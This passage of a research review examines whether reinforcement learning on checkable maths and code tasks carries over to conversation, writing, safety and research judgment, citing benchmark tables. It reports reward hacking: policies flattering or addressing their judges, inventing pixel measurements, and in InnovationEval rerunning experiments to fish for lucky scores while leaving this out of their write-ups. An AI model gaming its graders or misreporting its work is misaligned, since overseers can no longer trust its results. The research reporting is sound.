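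The other combinations of prompts and reward fit this pattern. On mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model changed the MATH500 score by one point and the Arena-Hard score by less than two. On questions from many fields, the same replacement also changed MATH500 by one point, but it raised Arena-Hard from 65.9% to 73.7%. General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained with a verifier on 46 times as many of these questions, still scored 65.0% on Arena-Hard.

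Yin and colleagues conclude that gains in mathematics and code depend little on the prompts or the reward, while gains in conversation depend on both. The difference in transfer between the two kinds of training varies by benchmark. The chat-trained model achieved 93% of the mathematics-trained model's gain on MATH500 but only 61% on AIME. The mathematics-trained model achieved 45% of the chat-trained model's gain on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. On AIME and Arena-Hard alone, mathematics training appears to transfer better.

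### Using both rewards

Developers can usually train with more than one reward, so the researchers also combined them. The mixed runs split 5,000 prompts equally between mathematics and chat. The sequential runs used 5,000 prompts in each stage, so they had twice as much training as the mixed runs.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, reward model for everything | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
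| Mixed, verifier for mathematics and reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Mathematics with a verifier, then chat with a reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat with a reward model, then mathematics with a verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Every combination kept the gains in mathematics and most of the gains in conversation. The smaller differences are hard to interpret because scores rose by two points on MATH500 and 1.5 points on AIME when the researchers repeated the first run in the table with a different random seed.

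These results are only weak evidence that mathematics training undoes gains in conversation. On AlpacaEval, every combination of mathematics and chat training scored below the 61.2% that chat training reached alone, but that figure may be unusually high. The same chat-only run scored 45.1% two-thirds of the way through training, and chat training with two smaller reward models ended at 54.0% and 53.5%. On Arena-Hard, both sequential runs did slightly better than chat training alone.

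### Checks on the result

A language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, judged all of these conversations, and no people did. It may favor the same features as the reward model, which was trained partly on AI-labeled data. A policy that learned to score well with the reward model would then also score well with the judge, whether or not human readers preferred its responses. When Yin and colleagues used a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained model's lead over the mathematics-trained one shrank from 31 points to 13 on AlpacaEval and from 15 to 8 on Arena-Hard. However, Gemini gave all the models lower scores, and the ratios between those scores hardly changed on Arena-Hard and rose slightly on AlpacaEval.

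The chat-trained model also wrote longer answers, with a median of 729 tokens on AlpacaEval against about 440 for the models trained with a verifier. It still led by 14 points on Arena-Hard, 77.0% to 62.8%, after a statistical adjustment for length and formatting. The adjustment can't correct for subtler features that raise judges' scores, such as a flattering opening or a confident tone.

The verifier's advantage on the hardest problems is also uncertain. With the 4-billion-parameter model, mathematics training beat chat training on AIME by 2.6 points, not much more than the difference between two random seeds. With Qwen3-8B-Base, chat training scored higher, 15.7% to 13.5%. These runs limited responses to about 3,000 tokens and did not use the long reasoning that stronger models use on such problems, so they may understate the gains from training with a verifier.

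### How much depends on the starting model

A base model has to learn to answer a question and then stop, and training on either checkable answers or human preferences can teach it that. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the base model's responses reached the 4,096-token limit. After mathematics training, only 3.2% did, and that change alone would raise a conversation score.

The same effect may account for part of the improvement in mathematics. Yin and colleagues report that wrong answers due to faulty reasoning on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to about 20% and that formatting errors were always rare. But they counted degenerate responses, such as endless repetition, as reasoning errors, so a model that only stopped repeating itself would appear to reason better.

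Their runs with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started from a model that already followed instructions, so it had less of this to learn. Mathematics training raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8% to 23.3% and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0% to 27.2%. Chat training raised AlpacaEval to 35.1% and Arena-Hard to 45.9%. Each kind of training added only three or four points on the mathematics benchmark MATH500.

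Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) report an even clearer result in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 6,000 example responses so that it could converse and write out its reasoning. They then used GRPO to train three versions for 120 steps each, one on chat prompts with a reward model, one on mathematics with a verifier, and one on an equal mixture of the two. The last column gives scores on WildBench, which compares a model's answers to real users' requests with GPT-4's on a scale from −100 to 100.

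| Training after fine-tuning | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Chat only | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Half chat, half mathematics | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Mathematics only | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |

Here, mathematics training left conversational performance unchanged, and chat training raised mathematics scores by less than a point. In a parallel set of runs with a model that answered without reasoning first, chat training raised MATH-500 from 13.0% to 18.8%, but mathematics training again did not improve conversation. Training on the mixture improved both skills.

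The Qwen base models' large gains in conversation after training on mathematics therefore probably come mostly from learning to give a usable answer. Almost any training provides that benefit, and only once, so these gains are weak evidence that practice on checkable problems will keep improving a model's advice or prose.

Bhaskar and colleagues also tested four released models trained to reason about mathematics and found them poor at conversation. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored −29.8 on WildBench, compared with 22.2 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. But only one of the four, a SimpleRL-Zoo model, was trained through RLVR alone. The others learned largely by imitating stronger reasoning models, so they are weak evidence about RLVR.

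The SimpleRL-Zoo model is more informative because it started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, as one of the researchers' own chat-trained models. On WildBench, the base model scored −65.8, the SimpleRL-Zoo model 4.9 and the chat-trained model 13.4. On a creative-writing test, the SimpleRL-Zoo model, which was trained on mathematics, scored slightly higher than the chat-trained model, 53.2 to 50.7. This counts against the claim that mathematics-trained models are worse at every kind of open-ended work, but it doesn't show that training on mathematics improves fiction writing, because different teams trained the two models on different amounts of data and a language model graded the stories.

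### Letting a model think before it answers

RLVR may help open-ended work more by teaching models to reason at length than through its training tasks. People plan a speech or a difficult email before writing it, and a model might benefit from doing the same. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this with a method they call reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking. The policy writes a plan and then a response, and a reward model scores only the response, so training reinforces whatever planning leads to better-scoring responses.

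For each model that thought first, the researchers trained a matching model that answered immediately, with the same prompts and the same reward model. The thinking models did better on average in conversation in all six GRPO comparisons. The gain was largest for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, no thinking | AlpacaEval 2, thinking | WildBench, no thinking | WildBench, thinking |
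|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.6 | 58.7 | 42.0 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.6 | 50.5 | 37.4 | 46.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no fine-tuning first | 29.8 | 34.0 | −4.8 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no fine-tuning first | 48.4 | 54.0 | 13.4 | 22.2 |

Imitating examples of planning does not explain the thinking models' lead. Those in the first two rows had imitated examples written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but those in the last two rows had no examples to imitate and still led. Asking for a plan is not enough either. Prompting the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think first cut its AlpacaEval score from 42.0% to 21.8%.

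After training, the best model listed the constraints in the request, grouped ideas into themes, and revised earlier parts of its plan. The benefit for creative writing was less consistent. The thinking model scored higher in five of the six comparisons, but in the other, its score fell from 84.2 to 80.9.

The researchers also ranked responses to 50 WildBench prompts without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the thinking model to its counterpart 62% of the time. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight, so this is a weak check on the automatic scores.

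Thinking can also help a model exploit a flawed reward. When the researchers added a bonus for the word "absolutely", 96% of the thinking model's responses contained it by step 70, compared with 19% of the non-thinking model's. In runs without this bonus, the rate of self-praise rose by 22 percentage points in the thinking model and by 11 in the non-thinking model. Some of this self-praise may have impressed the judges.

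### Preference training in strong reasoning models

The models so far were weak at mathematics by current standards. *Nemotron-Cascade*, the report on a group of NVIDIA reasoning models, covers stronger ones. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes an RLHF stage of about 800 steps that came after extensive fine-tuning on mathematics, code and other subjects and before any RLVR. The team removed prompts about mathematics and competitive programming from this stage, because it trusted verifiers more than the reward model there. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model:

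| Test | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 71.6 | 75.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 71.7 | 89.9 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 66.3 | 45.5 |

This model could already answer in the expected format, so learning the format can't explain a gain of more than 10 points in programming. The team attributes the gain to RLHF making responses less wordy and repetitive, which let the model get further within its limit on response length. That improvement is useful, but it could happen without the reward model teaching the model anything about programming. A training run that only penalized length would show how much of the gain comes from shorter responses.

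The two other models in the report lost 12 and 21 points on IFEval. Bhaskar and colleagues also saw one Llama model's IFEval score drop from 75.6% to 57.1% during their training. A reward model trained on people's choices tends to give a higher score to the response that reads better, even if it breaks an exact instruction such as a ban on commas.

Training on checkable tasks can also hurt open-ended work. When NVIDIA's team trained the model to follow exact instructions and rewarded it only through a rule-based check, its scores on open-ended requests got worse. A model can pass such a check with stilted text because the check doesn't penalize it. In these cases, the rule-based and preference rewards favor different changes to the same response, so more of one kind of training can't substitute for the other.

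### Losing the ability to converse

Training a model only on checkable tasks can seriously damage its ability to converse. In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images, using 600,000 examples sorted into six categories. Five of the categories, including reading charts, solving problems with diagrams and counting objects, have answers that a program can check. The sixth, describing images and following instructions, relies partly on a language-model judge.

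The table shows how Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct did on three benchmarks of visual conversation and instruction following:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 64.8 |
| The five checkable categories | 26.8 |
| The same, with better instructions on how to format answers | 47.7 |
| All six categories | 70.6 |

After training on the checkable categories, the model gave terse answers to everything, including requests for a detailed description. Better instructions recovered more than half of the drop in its open-ended score, so the model had kept much of its ability but stopped using it. Adding the open-ended category to the training raised that score above its starting level without reducing the gains elsewhere.

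The open-ended prompts helped only with a suitable reward. In another run, the researchers kept all six categories but scored every answer with a program designed to check mathematics. The visual conversation score ended at 34.3, while scores on charts and diagrams were within a point of the full method's. Such a program will almost never match a free-form caption to its reference, so the captions probably gave the policy hardly any signal.

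Sarch and colleagues came close to testing open-ended prompts with a verifier, the combination missing from Yin and colleagues' experiment, but a mathematics checker is poorly suited to judging captions. A checklist is a fairer test, and Bhaskar and colleagues compared their method with another team's model that had learned from checklist scores, starting from the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training on checklist scores raised the AlpacaEval score from 37.1% to 40.2%, while their method, which combined a reward model with thinking, raised it to 50.5%. The two teams' training differed in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

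Open-ended training alone didn't transfer to checkable visual tasks either. When Sarch and colleagues trained the same Qwen model only on captions and instructions, its scores in the other five categories fell by 2.1 to 7.7 points. Scores rose in every category when they spread the same total of 100,000 examples across all six. The drop from open-ended training alone again differs from Yin and colleagues' finding that chat training helped Qwen base models with mathematics.

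One weakness of the recovery in visual conversation is that Qwen3-32B, the language model that scored open-ended answers during training, was also a judge in the evaluation. Early in the project, the policy learned to address this judge directly. It ended answers by claiming that they met all requirements, and it made up pixel measurements to seem thorough. The researchers instructed the judge to give the lowest score to any answer containing self-praise, and they report that stricter guidelines solved the problem.

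### What human readers prefer

Evidence from human readers is scarce. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared creative writing by reasoning models with writing by models not trained to reason, without knowing which was which. The reasoning models received 55.2% of the votes. The result differed between model families and between readers, one of whom chose the reasoning models 80% of the time and another only 36.7%.

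One of the comparisons was between GPT-4o and the reasoning model that replaced it as ChatGPT's default. Many users had complained that the newer model's writing was colder, but on average the study's readers did not agree. The two models differ in far more than their reasoning training, as the study acknowledges, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training.

No published study appears to have asked people to compare stories or advice from the same model before and after RLVR on mathematics or code. Professional annotators preferred Motwani and colleagues' trained model, but that model was trained on stories. The gap is serious because language-model judges are least reliable on this kind of writing. The experiment would be cheap, since Yin and colleagues' training runs took about three hours each and a few hundred blind comparisons by practiced readers would cost a few thousand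 dollars.

### Creative variety

A model can write stories that are individually good but very similar to one another. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which training on preferences consistently made responses less varied in wording, structure and ideas. The paper also finds a similar narrowing under RLVR. After training, a model's solutions to problems it practiced on become similar enough to help identify which problems were in the training data. Similar solutions to an algebra problem are harmless, and the finding doesn't establish that the model's stories also become more alike.

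Checkable rewards do not always reduce variety in open-ended text. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) turned high-quality reference responses into rules about content and style, and used the rules as a reward for open-ended generation. It then sampled five responses to each prompt and measured how much wording they shared, with lower scores meaning more variety. The model trained on the rules scored 24.0, one trained with a reward model 23.9, and the model without either kind of training 23.7. These scores are practically the same, although the paper presents them as an improvement in diversity. The measure also counts only shared phrases, so five stories with the same plot in different words would look varied.

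Variety may help mathematics training in turn, since GRPO learns only from differences between attempts. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) tested a form of instruction tuning designed to make responses more creative and varied, followed by RL on mathematics. On AMC, a set of competition problems, RL added 5.0 points to the more varied model's score and 0.6 to the ordinary model's. On MATH, it added 3.5 points to both, so the more varied model finished ahead only because it had started ahead.

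No one seems to have measured the direct effect of mathematics or code training on creative variety yet. A suitable test would be to sample many stories for each prompt before and after training, then have readers count the distinct plots and voices.

### Refusing harmful requests

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect on safety more directly. It compares six Qwen models trained with RLVR on mathematics or code, and two trained by SFT, with the models they started from. Each model received about 1,400 harmful or provocative requests, and an automatic classifier judged whether each response was harmful. On average, the rate of harmful responses fell by 3 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 25 points after SFT.

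The researchers also offer a theoretical reason why RLVR should preserve safety. Suppose a model can respond to a prompt in several ways. Each way has a probability $s$ of being safe and a probability $g$ of earning the reward, and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. With averages taken over the starting policy, the change in safety under the ideal policy is at most

$$\frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]}, \qquad w=e^{g/\beta}$$

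If safe and unsafe ways of responding are equally likely to earn the reward, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. This condition seems to hold for a request for bomb-making instructions, because a mathematics verifier gives no reward for any response to it. But the formula treats each prompt separately, while in real training, updates on mathematics problems change the same parameters that produce the response to the harmful request. The theory therefore assumes that training on one kind of prompt doesn't affect responses to another, and we need the experiments to find out whether it does.

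Their average hides some increases in harmful behavior. On the largest set, 1,000 requests from a collection called BeaverTails, four of the six RLVR models gave more harmful responses than before, by 0.6 to 5.8 points. The average fell because of two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialized model that had given harmful responses to 63% of the requests. The models that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct give a better idea of the effect on a model with ordinary safety training:

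| Model | Harmful responses on BeaverTails |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% |
| The same, after RLVR on mathematics | 15.7% |
| OpenThinker-32B, after SFT on reasoning examples | 27.5% |
| s1.1-32B, after SFT on reasoning examples | 50.3% |

The increase after RLVR is larger than sampling error explains, though on the four smaller sets the same model's rate changed by no more than about 2.5 points. RLVR did much less damage than SFT, but "unchanged" is too strong. The SFT models also came from other developers, so the data they imitated may have mattered as much as the method. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites other studies in which models that learned to reason by imitation refused fewer harmful requests than the models they started from.

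These tests involved simple requests and reliable answer checks, so they don't rule out the broader misconduct that Anthropic's researchers observed after a model learned to cheat on coding tests.

### Admitting that a question has no answer

An ordinary correctness check gives no credit for saying that a problem can't be solved, while a guess that is right one time in ten earns 0.1 on average, so training favors guessing. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this effect on mathematics problems that lacked necessary information or were ambiguous. Standard reinforcement learning could reduce the rate at which models declined to answer by more than 80%, and the models confidently made up answers instead.

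When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, the models largely recovered the habit of declining to answer such problems, with little loss of accuracy on solvable ones. Including these problems effectively made this part of honesty checkable, because whoever removes a necessary fact from a problem knows that it no longer has an answer.

Training against an answer key works less well for most of the honesty people want in conversation, because nobody can prepare a key for how doubtful a model should sound about a stranger's marriage or whether it should tell a beginner that their novel is dull. Shi and colleagues studied mathematics, and no controlled study appears to have measured whether RLVR on mathematics or code makes a model more or less candid when giving this kind of advice.

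## What the strongest models of 2026 show on checkable and judgment-heavy work

The controlled experiments on transfer used small models, and in several of them mathematics training did little to improve conversation once a model could already answer a question and stop. The strongest models of 2026 were trained for far longer and on far more kinds of tasks, and transfer may work better at that scale, as Amodei expects. But their developers don't publish what they train on, so outsiders can only compare how the finished models do on work that is easy to check and on work that is not.

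Some tasks that require judgment can still be graded by a program. When a model chooses the next experiment, for example, a program can often score the outcome, so developers can use RLVR to train experiment planning if the experiments are quick. Grading a philosophical argument also takes judgment, but no program can settle whether the grade is right, so training a model to do it requires human judgments somewhere in the reward.

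### METR's longer and more open-ended tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress in "time horizons". It times people on a large set of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds at a given rate, such as half the time. At that rate, a model with a horizon of eight hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person eight hours. In METR's original plot, the horizon of the best models doubled every four months.

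*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated this work on November 20, adding tasks that would take people much longer and tasks that are more open-ended, like those in AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

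In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. METR also rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. Both findings can be true if a design can clear the bar without being good enough for METR to want to use it.

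In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. LLM judges do this kind of scoring, so the result matters for training as well as for evaluation. Specific criteria like those in *MoReBench* avoid part of the problem, because the judge doesn't have to decide whether an argument is good overall.

METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Every data point takes experts' time, and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be converted into a doubling time. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and called for much more work of this kind. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

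### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on its own researchers' use of AI agents, and these figures reflect ordinary work more closely than a benchmark does. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

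A second post on November 18, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), describes where the agents' performance remains uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. This figure is compatible with the September announcement, because an agent can finish some tasks that take days and still fail at more than half of these shorter ones. OpenAI also found that its models did worse on tasks assigned by employees than on the easier and more verifiable tasks in METR's original set.

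The results by type of work don't fit well with the idea that the missing answer key causes this difference. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs and failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model. Much of that software is easy to test, since a program can compare its outputs and speed with those of the old version. Deciding whether a training run looks healthy seems to leave more room for interpretation. The size of the codebase, or knowledge that colleagues share but never write down, could explain the failures at least as well as a lack of checks.

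### A gap of 33 times, or of 20 months

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work. He compared the horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on internal work with those that benchmark scores imply for models of the same strength. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

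A ratio like this can also be expressed as a delay. If horizons double every $d$ months, a ability with a horizon $r$ times shorter is behind by

$$d\,\log_2 r = 4 \times \log_2 33 \approx 20 \text{ months}$$

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If performance on real work improved at the same rate as performance on the benchmarks, it would reach today's benchmark level in less than two years.

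In a November essay, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Whether the gap is growing depends on how it is measured. Suppose the horizon is 64 hours for verifiable tasks and 2 hours for open-ended ones, and both double every four months. Four months later they are 128 hours and 4 hours. The difference has grown from 62 hours to 124, but the ratio is still 32 and open-ended tasks are still 20 months behind. The ratio and the delay are more serious measures of falling behind, and they would grow only if the open-ended horizon doubled more slowly than the verifiable one.

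Naam argues that it does. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. But four months covers only about one doubling, and employees may give agents messier tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

The 33-fold figure is also less certain than the trend. Naam's benchmark horizons are estimates converted from a general index of AI capabilities, not METR's direct measurements, and METR's own horizons depend on how long people took. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If an error that large narrowed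 the gap, a 14-fold difference would remain. Counting failed human attempts would widen the gap, because it raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

Differences in tester skill could also bias the trend. If METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical tester. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

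### TasteVal: better experiments than the experts'

The most encouraging evidence about judgment comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of "research taste", which the paper defines as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal supplies the problem, so it measures only how well models design experiments and interpret the results. Its eight tasks cover work such as curating pretraining data, fine-tuning models and modeling human preferences.

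The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent writes all the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The model then plans the next experiment, and this continues until it has used 40 hours of computing time on one H100 GPU or 120 hours have passed. The coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so being better at programming gives a model no advantage.

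Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same coding agent and budgets, but could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models.

The main measure is a compute multiplier, the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed to reach it. If an expert's best result took all 40 hours and a model matched it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an average human run. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model probably does better than the experts, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 1.68, with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81, which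 includes 1, meaning no advantage.

The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, a rate that would increase it 16-fold in a year. The quality of their final results relative to the expert's has grown much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023, or about 1.8-fold a year, with no sign of acceleration.

A small gain in quality can appear as a large saving in time because results usually improve quickly at first and slowly later. Suppose a model's final result after 40 hours is only 10% better than the expert's. If the last part of the run brings little improvement, the model may have passed the expert's score after 15 hours, for a multiplier of 2.7. The saving is valuable to a laboratory short of GPUs, but it doesn't mean that the model finds far better solutions.

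Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to be easy to verify, with quick feedback. A model gets a score after every submission, so it can abandon a bad idea within hours. It can also attempt the same task repeatedly from the same starting point, which Patel considers necessary for practice. TasteVal therefore shows that models can exercise good judgment when feedback comes quickly. A scientist choosing a research direction may wait years to learn whether the choice was good, and a novelist may never get a clear answer.

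### InnovationEval: a clear score and a poor result

Results from Epoch AI indicate that a clear score isn't enough. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) summarize InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers recently published. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

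OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times the budget in TasteVal, to develop a new technique that would beat a strong existing one. They had no internet access and had to come up with the idea, write the code, run the experiments and analyze the results. Epoch also tested models that knew about SDPO, to see how much of the difficulty lay in having the idea:

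| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | At most 35% of SDPO's gains, or 15% after allowing for slower training |
| Fable 5 | None | No real improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably from its training data | The highest score, using part of SDPO, but below the original |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably from its training data | Gave up on SDPO after several poor experiments |
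| Fable 5 | The text of the paper | Below the original |

Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. The models that knew about SDPO still fell short of it, so implementing ideas remains a bottleneck, as does coming up with them.

The two models that had not seen the paper also exaggerated their success. When they stopped making progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which can raise the best score by chance. If a useless technique's score varies randomly from run to run, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. A person therefore had to check all the work. In TasteVal, by contrast, an automated auditor with human confirmation found no reward hacking in the official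 submissions of the current frontier models.

Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that recent models do far better than those of a year ago. The test may be harsher than it looks, since it compares the models with a technique chosen because it had worked, whereas many human attempts to invent one fail and are never published. It also covers only one invention. Several human researchers given the same 3,000 GPU-hours and starting code would provide a fairer standard, as TasteVal's experts do.

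The two results are compatible because TasteVal gives the model a well-defined problem and a reliable programmer, while InnovationEval requires it to find an original idea and make it work. Both have automatic scores, so the large difference between the results shows that a model's performance on a task depends on more than how easily a program can check it.

### What finished models can reveal about transfer

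None of these studies measures transfer directly, since that would require knowing which training caused a gain. Suppose a new model scores 20 points higher than its predecessor on checkable tasks and 10 points higher on tasks that experts grade. If the developer trained only on checkable tasks, half of the improvement may have carried over. But the published scores could be the same with no transfer if the developer also bought thousands of expert-written rubrics for the graded tasks, because training on those could account for all 10 points.

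Laboratories train models on judgment-heavy work, using example answers and criteria that they pay professionals to write. METR's rating for evaluation design rose from "clearly below" to "borderline above the bar", but that may therefore reflect transfer, direct training, better pretraining or a combination. Opus 5.5's success on TasteVal is also hard to interpret, because its developer could have trained it on similar experiments with automatic scores.

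Weak results on open-ended tasks are ambiguous too. These tasks may be harder than the checkable ones, or developers may have trained less on them. Graders' standards can also differ, so a model that disappoints METR's staff might satisfy someone else.

Low scores still limit how much transfer can have achieved so far. The laboratories' training, whatever its mixture, did not produce a model that could design an evaluation METR's staff found useful. That would be surprising if practice on checkable tasks already gave models general judgment. Such practice may or may not have contributed a large part of the judgment they do have.

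An experiment could measure how much of a frontier model's skill at judgment-heavy work transfers from training on checkable tasks, though only the companies that train these models could run it. They would train two copies of the same model, one on the usual mixture and one with every judgment-heavy task replaced by more checkable ones. Experts would then grade both copies' work on open-ended tasks without knowing which was which. If the second copy did about as well, transfer would account for most of that skill at frontier scale.
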